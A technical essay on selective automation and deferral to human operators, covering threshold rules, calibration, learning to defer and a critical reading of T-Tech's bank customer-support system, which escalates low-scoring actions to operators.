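# Selective automation with human deferral: how deployed systems learn from operators when to act and when to hand over

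## How a system decides whether to act or hand over

Selective automation divides work between a machine-learning system and people. The system handles the cases it will probably get right and passes the rest to an operator, a human worker who can approve, correct or take over what it does. This handover is generally called deferral, though in customer service the usual word is escalation. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives content moderation as a current example, in which software filters out posts that are easily recognised as inappropriate and moderators screen the rest. In any field, the system usually decides whether to act or defer by comparing a number with a cutoff.

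Suppose a bank customer tells support that the phone number on their account is out of date. A language model processes the chat and the state of the operator's screen, then proposes the next action, a message asking for the new number. A second model processes the same input and the proposed action, then estimates how likely the action is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.93, above the bank's threshold of 0.90, so the software sends the message without an operator checking it. The customer replies with the new number and adds that somebody stole the old phone. The first model now proposes confirming the change and closing the chat, but the score is 0.58. The software leaves the chat open and hands the case to an operator, who realises that the stolen phone means blocking the banking app first, does so, and returns the case to the software.

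*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) describes a system of this design that the company T-Tech runs in production. The paper calls the first model the policy and the second the critic. The critic learns from operators' past acceptances and corrections. Only critical actions need a score. These are actions that affect the customer or the company, such as sending a message or ending a conversation.

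### Coverage and precision

Here are ten invented actions from such a system, sorted by score, with the verdict an operator would have reached on each.

| Proposed action | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the new phone number | 0.98 | right |
| Send a card's delivery date | 0.95 | right |
| Confirm a new address | 0.92 | right |
| Close a chat after the customer says thanks | 0.88 | right |
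| Promise a refund of a fee | 0.81 | wrong |
| Transfer the chat to the loans team | 0.77 | right |
| Send the steps for resetting a PIN | 0.70 | right |
| Close a chat with a question still open | 0.62 | wrong |
| Send a branch's opening hours | 0.55 | right |
| Announce that a blocked card works again | 0.40 | wrong |

The system acts without asking when an action's score is at or above the threshold τ. Coverage is the share of decisions the system takes without review, and precision is the share of those decisions that are right. With τ at 0.75, the system executes the six highest-scoring actions out of ten, and five of the six are right, so coverage is 60% and precision is 83%. Other values of τ give other combinations of coverage and precision.

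| Threshold τ | Actions executed | Coverage | Right among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 100% | 7 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 80% | 6 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 60% | 5 | 83% |
| 0.85 | 4 | 40% | 4 | 100% |

Coverage can only fall as the threshold goes up. Precision tends to rise, but not at every step. Going from 0.75 to 0.80, for example, removes a correct transfer but keeps the mistaken refund, so precision drops from 83% to 80%. With thousands of cases, these dips mostly disappear, provided that higher scores go with fewer mistakes.

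Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define the same quantities formally. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers case $x$ and 0 if it declines. Coverage is the expected value of $g(x)$. Selective risk is the expected error on answered cases, calculated as the expected value of (error × $g(x)$) divided by coverage, and precision is one minus selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which shows all the trade-offs available with a given model and score. They tested this on an image classifier that labelled small photographs with about 93.5% accuracy. Declining a little over a fifth of the pictures reduced the error on the rest to 0.9%, while allowing a 5% error rate let them keep 96% of the pictures. The last few points of precision therefore required giving up by far the most coverage.

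### Two ways for a score to be good

A score can be good in two ways, which people often confuse. Calibration is how closely scores match the frequency of right actions. For example, about 80% of actions scored 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well scores rank right actions above wrong ones.

In the example the ten scores add up to 7.58, so a calibrated score would lead one to expect seven or eight right actions, and there are seven. That is about as much as ten cases can show about calibration. For discrimination, pair each of the seven right actions with each of the three wrong ones. In 17 of the 21 pairs the right action has the higher score, which is 81%. (Statisticians know this figure as the area under the ROC curve; 50% would mean that the ranking is no better than chance.)

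Halving every score ruins calibration, because the scores then imply that fewer than four of the ten actions are right, when seven are. But the order of the actions doesn't change, so a threshold of 0.425 selects the same four actions that 0.85 did before. If all ten actions instead get a score of 0.70, calibration is perfect because seven of the ten are right. The score is useless, though, because at any threshold the system executes either all the actions or none.

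Discrimination therefore determines which combinations of coverage and precision are possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on the same classifier, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One score was the largest output of the network's final layer. The other measured how much the output varied when the network was run several times with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

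Agents with nearly equal accuracy can need very different numbers of human reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, tested AI agents on audit questions about patient records, with the less confident answers going to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability requirement, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Since their accuracy was so close, the difference must come mostly from how well each agent's stated confidence picked out its own mistakes.

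Calibration matters a great deal if an organisation computes the threshold from costs. It matters less if the organisation has labelled cases to experiment on, because it can try out thresholds and keep the one that works. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that an accurate ranking is often sufficient.

### The cost rule

Say that a human check costs $c_l$ (the l is for labour) and an error that nobody catches costs $c_w$, which is larger. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed action is right. Handing over costs $c_l$, whatever happens. Acting costs nothing if the action is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, so on average it costs $(1-p)\,c_w$. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

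$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the scores are calibrated. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an operator can set it by deciding how many checks are worth making to prevent one bad message, without putting a dollar price on either.

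If an error costs four times as much as a check by an operator, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An action with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected error cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 checks, which is less than the cost of one check, so the system acts. If an error costs twenty times as much as a check, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. The same action then has an expected error cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4 checks, so the system hands it to the operator.

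For the ten actions above, the first ratio gives a coverage of 60% and the second a coverage of 20%. Taking the scores at face value, the bank in the first case should expect to pay the equivalent of 6.8 checks in total at τ = 0.75, against 7.5 at 0.60 and 7.1 at 0.85. These are small differences, and a threshold somewhat off the best value does little harm here. A threshold meant for a different cost ratio does a lot. Keeping τ at 0.75 when errors really cost twenty checks brings the expected bill to 17.8, and having an operator check all ten actions would cost only 10. (With hindsight 0.85 would have been the better choice at the first ratio too, because the refund at 0.81 turned out wrong. The rule is about averages over many cases and ten is not many.)

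The ratio also differs between actions. Promising money that the bank does not owe is harder to undo than closing a chat too early, which annoys the customer but leaves them able to write again. The rule therefore implies a separate threshold for each kind of action, and T-Tech's design allows thresholds to vary with an action's importance.

These ideas predate language models. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input, and showed how the error rate and the refusal rate depend on each other. The literature calls this the reject option. In its usual form, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of $c$, and the system should answer only if it is at least $1-c$ confident. This is the rule above with $c = c_l/c_w$. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo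 and Mohri mention that $c$ might stand for the cost of routing a call to a customer representative. They also point out that for a yes-or-no question, refusing is never better than answering once $c$ reaches one half, because a coin flip has an expected penalty of one half.

### When nobody can name the costs

Often nobody can put a number on how bad an error would be. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that disengages itself, and prefer a method that doesn't need such estimates. This approach is called selective classification. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The first is to set a maximum error rate and find the greatest coverage within it, which is the problem of a company with a quality standard. The second is to set a minimum coverage and find the lowest error rate that allows it, which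 is the problem of a company with too few operators.

T-Tech uses the first. Its business side sets a precision that critical actions must exceed, for instance 0.9, and its engineers choose τ to meet it, measuring precision by how often operators would accept the actions. This target differs from a cost-rule threshold of 0.9 because precision is an average over everything the system executes, while the cost rule applies to the least certain action it lets through. If the scores in the example are true probabilities, the top five actions average 0.91, which satisfies a target of 0.9, even though the fifth has a score of only 0.81. Adding the sixth, at 0.77, would bring the average below the target. A bank that adopts this target therefore implicitly assumes that an error costs between 4.3 and 5.3 checks. If an error actually costs twenty checks, the system meets its target but still executes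 actions that it should have handed over.

Easy cases raise such an average, so it can meet the target even when doubtful cases fall below it. The larger the share of routine cases, the further below the target the least certain accepted action can be.

### Two thresholds for yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether to refund a charge or whether two records belong to the same customer. For these, a system can use a single score, the probability $p$ that the answer is yes, and act when $p is close to 1 or 0. It can answer yes at 0.97 and no at 0.03 with equal confidence, and hand over to a human only when $p$ is in the middle.

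This is Chow's rule again. A yes is right with probability $p$ and a no with probability $1-p$, so a system that requires at least $1-c$ confidence says yes when $p$ is above $1-c$, says no when it is below $c$, and hands over in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example $c = 0.2$, which puts the cutoffs at 0.8 and 0.2. True probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then both lead to a yes, so a score only needs to be accurate near the cutoffs.

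The band can be asymmetric. Suppose a wrong refund costs 20 times as much as an operator's check, and a wrong refusal costs 4 times as much. By the same reasoning, applied to each answer separately, the system should refund when the probability that a refund is correct is above 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, refuse when it is below 1/4 = 0.25, and send everything in between to an operator.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) starts from a fixed number of reviews instead of from costs. If the reviewer is always right, checking a case removes an expected min(p, 1 − p) errors. That is 0.5 errors at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.95, so an organisation that wants the most correct decisions should review the cases with p nearest to 0.5. In the paper's simulations, most of the improvement came from the first reviews, and later ones added little.

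They also applied the method to a real record-matching system and report an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. (F1 combines precision with the share of true matches that the system finds.) I would be careful about basing a staff budget on that F1, because they had no correct answers for the pairs and computed it from the system's own scores, assuming those scores were calibrated. A badly overconfident matcher would have received an F1 at least as high.

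Customer support systems mostly use one threshold, because a low score for "send this message" is a reason not to send it but doesn't show which of the many other possible actions would be right.

### What the rule takes for granted

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, fixed costs and a human who is always right. None of the three holds exactly in practice.

If a system is miscalibrated so that every score is too high by μ, a threshold of τ works like a threshold of τ − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. With scores ten points too high and a threshold of 75%, the system executes actions that have a 65% chance of being right. At a cost ratio of four, the expected loss from errors on each of these actions equals 1.4 checks, while acting saves only one. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests of eight language models, overconfidence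 was more common than underconfidence, appearing in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

Those tests also give a reason to have ordinary code, rather than the model, compare the score with the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, supplied an accuracy figure for that type of case, and let each model choose between acting and escalating. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was about 54% for two models and above 90% for four others. Neither size nor model family predicted whether this figure would be low or high. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation raised the share of its choices that were optimal at that ratio only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%, and training on written-out calculations of the trade-off brought it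 close to 100%. Ordinary code makes the comparison correctly every time, though it still needs a good score to compare.

A score can be well calibrated on familiar cases and meaningless on new ones. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity, where similar past cases had different answers, from novelty, where there were no similar past cases. Most classifiers learn only how inputs relate to answers, not how usual an input is. When a bank launches a new kind of account, questions about it may get high scores even though the system has seen no similar cases. Catching them requires a separate test of how much a case differs from the training data.

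Deferring also costs more when operators are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the form of the rule but replaces the cost of a check with the marginal cost of a deferral, which is the expert's time plus the expected future cost of making the queue one case longer. The threshold for acting therefore falls as the backlog grows. In a rough example, a check costs 1, an error costs 4, each round of waiting costs 0.1 per case, and the operator has an even chance of finishing one case in each round. A case that joins an empty queue waits about two rounds, so deferring it costs about 1.2 and the threshold is 70%. A case behind nine others waits about twenty rounds, so deferring it costs about 3 and the threshold drops to 25%. When the queue is full, the system has to act on every case. This is optimal given the costs, but customers who write in at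 the busiest hour get the least certain answers.

Learning to defer gives up the third assumption, that the human is infallible. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly*. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on a rare unpigmented form. Under the reject option, it should pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every example.

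It is easy to add this to the cost rule. Let $h$ be the probability that the operator gets this particular case right, and assume that an operator's error costs as much as the system's. Handing over now costs $c_l + (1-h)\,c_w$, and acting pays when

$$p \ge h - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

With an operator who is right 90% of the time, the thresholds of 75% and 95% fall to 65% and 85%. If checks are free, the system should defer when $p$, the model's chance of being right, is no higher than $h$, the expert's chance, as Mozannar and Sontag prove.

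They also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. Their example has two groups of cases, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a model that can only draw a straight line between classes. If the model is trained alone, it fits neither group, because it must use one line for both. Training it with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and use its line on the smaller group, which a line can separate. Cortes and colleagues had made a related argument for the older setting, that the cases a simple model should decline may not be those where its own score is low, and that a separately learned rejection function can do better. T-Tech's critic is also a second model, but T-Tech trains it after the policy rather than jointly.

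The difficulty is measuring $h$, which requires records of both what operators decided and what was correct. Most companies only have the first. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) also challenges the usual assumption that human performance is independent of which cases the system defers. When one class is much rarer than the other, the deferred cases can be overwhelmingly of one kind, and the paper warns that an operator who sees the same kind of case repeatedly may judge it less accurately. If so, $h$ depends on the threshold, and a company can't measure it once and then use it to set the threshold.

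## T-Tech's support system: from watching operators to acting alone

T-Tech, the Moscow company behind the Russian-language model in *T-pro 2.0* (2025), built its support system from a kind of record that most companies already have. These records show what operators did, but not whether they were right. The operators answer a bank's customers by chat, using a business process management (BPM) system. It shows the chat alongside the customer's products, a search box for procedures, and a workspace where the operator follows a procedure by clicking buttons and filling in forms.

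Borovkov and colleagues introduced automation in stages. At first the software only logs what operators do. Then a policy trained on the logs suggests actions, and operators approve or correct the critical ones. Their decisions train a critic, and the software then executes critical actions by itself when the critic scores them high enough. T-Tech needs about two weeks to take a new process from the first logs to selective automation.

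### Logging

T-Tech logs the contents of the operator's screen, the chat, and every click, edit and form submission, along with details such as timestamps and the line of business. It usually does this for a week, or for at least one business cycle.

Hand-written parsers convert each screen into a short structured text, which the policy uses instead of screenshots. The text contains the last 30 chat messages, the customer's profile, the open procedure and any general announcements, such as news of an outage. Writing parsers by hand is feasible because a BPM system has a limited set of well-defined screens, unlike the open web. T-Tech also replaces names, phone numbers and other personal data with placeholders before training.

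Every step in a session then becomes a state–action pair. The state is the text of the screen and chat, and the action is what the operator did next. There are nine kinds of action: sending a message, opening a procedure, clicking a control, four ways of filling in a form, closing the chat and transferring it. In the phone-number case from the previous section, one state would contain the customer's new number and a form with an empty phone field, and the action would be to type the number there. In the next state, the field would be filled in and the action would be to click "next".

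The policy is Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, which T-Tech fine-tunes on these pairs. Larger models would have been too slow or too expensive for its servers. In training, each session forms one dialogue in chronological order, and the model learns to predict only the actions, with the screens as context. Before this fine-tuning, T-Tech can also train the model on internal texts, such as descriptions of the interface. A version of this step improved action accuracy by 5%.

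In one test, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 64,000 examples raised the share of correct action details from 55.9% to 71.2%. Giving every kind of action equal weight in the training set made the results worse at every size, probably because the model benefits from learning how often operators take each kind of action.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

Borovkov and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose models could do this job from instructions alone. They gave five models the same session context that the policy receives, along with a page of rules, such as searching for a procedure first. They measured tool accuracy, which is the share of steps at which a model chose the same kind of action as the operator. They also measured action accuracy, which requires the details to match too, such as which button to click, with some tolerance for paraphrased messages.

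| Model | Tool accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T-Tech's fine-tuned 7B policy | 79.15% | 65.48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.78% | 32.93% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.33% | 26.18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.01% | 27.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 42.40% | 27.83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning | 34.95% | 10.27% |

Borovkov and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is a prerequisite for reliable automation of this kind of work. I think the test supports a weaker conclusion. The rules in the prompt are generic and don't explain the bank's procedures, so an experienced operator from another bank might also do badly on the test. It also counts any departure from the logged action as an error, even if the alternative was equally valid, which favours a model that has learned these operators' habits. The researchers did not test agents whose instructions described the whole business process, because writing it all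 down would have taken enormous effort.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an agent that T-Tech later built for one narrow topic, the bank's referral programme. Staff wrote a knowledge base of about 47,000 tokens, and developers built seven tools for looking up rules and customer records. In a nine-day randomised trial, GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning closed 85.2% of conversations without an operator. The best fine-tuned model closed 84.4%, and a model trained to imitate GPT-5.5's answers closed 82.2%.

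So a prompted model can automate as much as a fine-tuned one, at least when the rules are written down and the agent, like the referral agent, only looks things up and answers, without changing anything in the bank's systems. GPT-5.5 is also newer than the models in the earlier test, and we can't tell how much of the difference comes from that. But a closed conversation can still contain a wrong answer. In offline tests, an AI judge flagged 15.8% to 17.5% of GPT-5.5's text answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, depending on whether the model critiqued its own draft first, compared with 8.6% for the best fine-tuned model. T-Tech wanted an in-house model anyway, to control costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier.

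The two systems also hand over differently. In the referral agent, handing over is one of four outcomes the model can choose. Its instructions are to do so when a request needs authority it doesn't have, when the customer asks for a person, or when a dispute remains unresolved. The BPM system instead relies on operators' verdicts collected in copilot mode.

### Copilot mode

A policy trained only on logs learns only from situations that operators got into, and operators are mostly competent. If the policy clicks the wrong button, it may land on a screen that rarely appears in the logs at that point in a conversation, where it is more likely to make another mistake. These errors build up over a long procedure.

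Copilot mode helps because operators correct the policy in situations that its own actions created. Borovkov and colleagues compare it to DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches.

The policy can carry out non-critical steps, such as opening a tab, on its own, but it must stop for approval before every critical action. If the operator accepts, the software executes the action and logs an acceptance. If not, the operator takes over and works by hand up to the next critical action, after which the policy resumes. The logs therefore contain operators' judgments of critical actions only. Operators don't label a needless detour through the wrong screen unless it leads to a bad message or a premature closing.

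Copilot mode also gives T-Tech a fairer measure of the policy than a comparison with old logs. There is often more than one good next step, so an operator can accept a suggestion even if they would have done something else. This is a success when measured by acceptance rate but an error when compared with the logs.

T-Tech adds operators' corrections to the policy's training data. Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 logged examples raised accuracy on a test set of previously rejected suggestions from 14.9% to 25.7%, and left accuracy on ordinary cases almost unchanged. The retrained policy still matched the operator's correction in only about a quarter of the test cases. Retraining wasn't going to remove the hard cases, so T-Tech needed a way to recognise them.

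### The critic

The critic is a language model of the same size as the policy. Its input is the text of the session so far, which the policy also receives, followed by the policy's proposed action. T-Tech trains it on the copilot verdicts to produce a single token, "accept" or "reject".

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the critic's score is the probability of "accept". Borovkov and colleagues found this more stable than adding a separate classification layer, which would have introduced new parameters to train from scratch. They trained the critic with the same settings as the policy.

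If operators accepted 80 out of 100 similar suggestions, training pushes the score for such suggestions towards 0.8. The score estimates how likely an operator is to accept the action, which isn't quite the same as how likely the action is to be right, because operators also reject suggestions over taste.

Borovkov and colleagues describe the critic's starting point in two ways. In one passage they write that it starts from the same Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint as the policy, which could mean the original Qwen model, before any training on T-Tech's data. In another they write that it starts from the action model, their other name for the policy. The trained policy is the more likely starting point, because they also write that the critic reuses what the policy has learned. In that case the critic has already been trained extensively on the bank's screens before it receives its first verdict.

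A simpler option would have been to skip the critic and use the policy's own confidence in its proposed action. Borovkov and colleagues compared the two methods on held-out verdicts, using each to decide whether to execute the action or defer.

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own confidence | 70.84% | 73.43% | 70.96% |
| Trained critic | 74.68% | 73.53% | 73.99% |

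Recall in such a test normally means the share of acceptable actions that the method would execute. The critic improves precision by almost four points but improves recall hardly at all.

One plausible reason for the gain is that the policy divides its probability among all the good ways to word a message. If there are five, each gets a low confidence even though an operator would accept any of them. The critic estimates only whether the proposed wording is acceptable.

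The gain is modest for a second 7-billion-parameter model, though the comparison may not measure performance where it matters most, among the high-scoring actions that are the only ones T-Tech executes. Each method made one yes-or-no decision per action, so the table describes a single cutoff, and two methods that perform similarly at a middling cutoff can differ a lot among their top-scoring actions. A comparison across all cutoffs would have shown whether these methods do.

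F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 72.1% for the policy's confidence and 74.1% for the critic. The published F1 figures are lower, most likely because all three columns are averages over the two verdicts, "accept" and "reject". If so, 74.68% partly measures how often "reject" was correct, and it can't be compared directly with a target such as 90% for executed actions.

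### From calibration to automation

Once the critic is in place, T-Tech begins selective automation with a calibration stage. During the session, the software acts or defers according to τ, but an operator always reviews the final action (normally closing the chat), regardless of its score. The operator can approve it, or reject it and then repair earlier mistakes or finish whatever is missing.

This replaces an approval at every critical action with one near the end of the session. It works well for catching unfinished work but less well for catching misleading messages, because the customer receives them before the operator looks, and the operator can then only send a correction. Calibration is therefore a trial with real customers, although a person still reviews each session before it ends.

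In the automation stage, the software can run a session from beginning to end. T-Tech can keep the human check on closings for longer if the system can't yet reliably judge when a case is finished. An operator can oversee several sessions at once because the software interrupts them only when a score is too low. After the operator deals with the problem, the policy continues from the updated screen.

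### Choosing the threshold

T-Tech chooses τ to meet its precision target, such as 0.9, and sets the initial value using copilot data held out from the critic's training.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 held-out suggestions, sorted into bands by the critic's score.

| Critic's score | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance in band | Coverage if τ is the band's lower end | Precision at that τ |
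|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 200 | 194 | 97% | 20% | 97.0% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 150 | 138 | 92% | 35% | 94.9% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 200 | 168 | 84% | 55% | 90.9% |
| 0.70–0.80 | 150 | 111 | 74% | 70% | 87.3% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 150 | 84 | 56% | 85% | 81.8% |
| below 0.50 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 100% | 74.0% |

At τ = 0.80 the software would execute 550 actions, of which operators accepted 500, a precision of 90.9%. At τ = 0.70 precision is only 87.3%, so the bank starts with 0.80.

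But with 550 actions, an observed precision of 90.9% is compatible with a true precision from about 88.5% to 93.3%, so the bank can't be sure it has met its target. Borovkov and colleagues describe comparing the estimate with the target but don't mention allowing for this margin of error.

Overall precision can also hide lower precision on one type of action. If operators accepted 380 of 400 clicks, transfers and closings (95%) but only 120 of 150 messages (80%), precision across the 550 actions would still be 90.9%. A separate threshold for messages would solve this problem, but it's unclear from the paper whether the production system has one.

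Engineers then adjust τ on live traffic during calibration. They follow a rolling estimate of precision on critical actions, although the software has executed many of these actions without anyone labelling them. They also track how often operators reject a closing and how often operators step in to make a correction. In the example, if operators rejected 60 of the first 400 closings, the bank might raise τ to 0.85 and see whether the number of rejections falls. T-Tech avoids trying many values in this way.

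Signals from whole sessions matter because errors accumulate within a session. If a session has five critical actions, each with an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all five are acceptable is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The real figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in difficult sessions and many are trivial. But a bank that targets 0.9 for actions shouldn't expect nine out of ten sessions to be free of problems.

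Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge that the first τ comes from offline data and is refined only to a limited extent online. They also acknowledge that the method assumes these signals will continue to track business results as traffic and procedures change.

### What a target of 0.9 costs

The paper doesn't include a coverage–precision curve or the values of τ that T-Tech uses, so readers can't tell how many decisions T-Tech has to hand over to reach a precision of 0.9, or how many more it would take to reach 0.95. In the invented example, a target of 0.95 would cut coverage from 55% to 20%, because precision at τ = 0.90 is just below 0.95.

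A slightly worse critic can meet the same precision target but automate far less, so the target alone doesn't determine coverage. If operators had accepted 160 of the 200 suggestions in the 0.80–0.90 band instead of 168, precision at τ = 0.80 would have been 89.5%. The bank would then have had to raise τ to 0.90, reducing coverage from 55% to 35%. Finer bands would reduce the loss, since τ could be set between 0.80 and 0.90.

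In copilot mode, operators accepted 50.81% of the policy's suggested messages. If at least 90% of executed messages must be acceptable, even a perfect critic could let through at most 50.81 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, of suggested messages. For closings, which operators accepted 84.81% of the time, the limit is about 94%. T-Tech's critic is far from perfect, so its coverage of messages at 90% precision must be lower than 56%, perhaps much lower. The company's automation rate doesn't show this coverage, because it is a share of sessions, not of decisions.

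### Guardrails and rollback

T-Tech sorts sessions into clusters by issue and trains a separate policy and critic for each cluster. If the bank changes its procedure for lost cards, results should get worse mainly in the lost-card cluster, and engineers can deal with it without raising τ for every cluster. But some clusters are small, and a critic trained on few examples may be unreliable, so T-Tech keeps those clusters in copilot mode until it has collected more.

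For each automated cluster, T-Tech monitors the estimated precision of critical actions, rejected closings and corrective interventions, along with business figures such as customer satisfaction and how often customers come back. If any of these crosses its limit, the software returns the cluster to copilot mode, where operators again approve or correct every critical action. This protects customers and produces new training data. T-Tech retrains the policy and critic on recent sessions, chooses a new τ, and puts the pair through calibration before it automates the cluster again.

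The new τ is needed because the retrained critic may score the same actions differently from the old one. The retrained policy also proposes different actions, so the old count of acceptances no longer applies.

Borovkov and colleagues list low critic scores among their defences against unfamiliar situations. This works only if unfamiliar cases get low scores, and Hendrickx and colleagues' distinction between ambiguity and novelty is a reason to doubt that they always will. Two other safeguards don't depend on the critic. Every day, automatic rules check the logs for unknown interface elements and alert staff if too many sessions fail the check. Fixed procedures also stop a session when it loops or no longer follows the expected process.

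The guardrails are sensible, but they react to problems only after customers have met them, and may react slowly in small clusters. With 20 closings a day, a rise in rejections from one to three a day could easily be chance, and it would take time to rule that out. If the human check on closings has ended, there are no rejections to count, so T-Tech has to rely more on customers' ratings and repeat contacts. Borovkov and colleagues warn that in rare scenarios both models can get worse in ways that don't show up in overall figures. They don't publish the limits that trigger a rollback or how often one has happened.

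### Does a person approve the messages?

The paper is inconsistent on the important question of whether an operator must approve messages before they are sent. In the main text, sending a message is a critical action, and in the automation stage the software executes critical actions without an operator if the critic's score is high enough. In the ethics statement, however, Borovkov and colleagues list sending messages among the high-risk actions that "require explicit human approval". The limitations section also has operators approving higher-risk steps.

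The main text and the ethics statement can't both be true of the automation stage. If an operator had to approve every message, a chat could finish without an operator only if it needed no reply, or if ready-made text from the bank's procedures didn't count as a message. But T-Tech reports that 45% of sessions in automation mode finished with no operator involved, which would be hard to achieve under that rule. So the main text more likely describes automation mode, and the ethics statement may be about copilot mode. If so, some customers receive messages about their bank accounts that nobody at the bank has read.

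## What an operator's acceptance or correction tells the system

The critic that lets messages through is trained on operators' verdicts, with every accepted suggestion treated as right and every corrected one as wrong. But operators sometimes reword a good message, and they sometimes approve a bad one because they are in a hurry.

When operators reject good suggestions, the critic's scores become too low and the software hands over work it could have done. When they accept bad ones, the scores become too high and the software later repeats the same mistakes unchecked. Mistaken acceptances are worse for customers and harder to find, but T-Tech has published a study only of mistaken rejections.

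### Why operators reject suggestions

Borovkov and colleagues took 9,370 suggestions that operators had rejected over four days of copilot mode and used simple rules to sort them into seven groups, by what the policy suggested and what the operator did instead.

| The policy suggested | The operator | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template or text message | did something else in the BPM system | 2,065 | 22.0% |
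| Closing the chat | carried on working | 1,899 | 20.3% |
| A free-form message | did something other than write | 1,879 | 20.1% |
| A message | sent one with different content | 1,792 | 19.1% |
| A message | edited or softened it | 766 | 8.2% |
| A step in a procedure | used a different control | 606 | 6.5% |
| A click | wrote to the customer | 363 | 3.9% |

Annotators then read 100 random examples from each group, along with the screen and chat text, and noted why the operator had probably rejected the suggestion. The researchers scaled these results up to the full size of each group. For example, if 40 of the 100 sampled closings had been acceptable, they would have counted 40% of all 1,899 closings as acceptable.

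Of the rejections, 43.2% were attributed to model error. The policy might propose closing a chat before the required steps were finished, or answer only one of a customer's two questions.

In another 37.2%, the operator rejected an acceptable suggestion. Some operators added an emoji or a softer phrase. Others opened an extra tab to check something the procedure didn't require, or followed a different but equally valid version of the procedure.

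Limits of the environment accounted for 6.9%. For example, a customer might send the key information as a photo, which a text-only model can't read, or the operator might know about an outage that nobody had entered in the system. The remaining 12.7% were rare patterns that fitted no category.

With 100 examples per group, sampling error alone could move each of these shares by up to about four points, so model errors may not outnumber acceptable suggestions. The annotators were also guessing at other people's motives, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. But the share of acceptable suggestions is so large that a rejection is still weak evidence of a mistake.

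The table shows one reason for this. In 62% of rejections, the policy proposed writing to the customer or closing the chat, and the operator did something else. This counts as a rejection even if the operator sent much the same message a minute later, after one more check.

Some of the model errors also came from incomplete input rather than poor judgment. Borovkov and colleagues estimate that up to about 26% of rejections may come from the way the software assembles and trims the model's input, which can leave out a crucial message or an earlier action. The operator sees the whole chat and rejects the suggestion, but the critic gets the same trimmed text as the policy and can't detect what was wrong. Fixing the input might help in these cases, but collecting more verdicts won't.

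If operators' only mistakes were rejecting acceptable actions, T-Tech's precision target would be stricter than it looks. Suppose operators would accept 90 of every 100 actions that the software executes. If 37.2% of the other ten are also acceptable, about 94 of the 100 are acceptable in total. This assumes that all 90 acceptances are correct and that the share of mistaken rejections is the same for high-scoring actions as for the rest.

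### Clicks and messages

Over one week, operators accepted 91.7% of suggested transfers, 86.73% of clicks and 84.81% of closings, but only 50.81% of free-text messages. Borovkov and colleagues attribute the gap to messages' sensitivity to tone, wording and policy constraints. Operators have their own preferences among the many good ways to word a message, while there is often only one right button to click.

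A rejected message is therefore probably weaker evidence of a mistake than a rejected transfer. The paper doesn't break down the reasons by type of action, so we don't know how much weaker. If 37.2% of rejected messages were acceptable, the share of acceptable messages would be about 69% instead of 51%.

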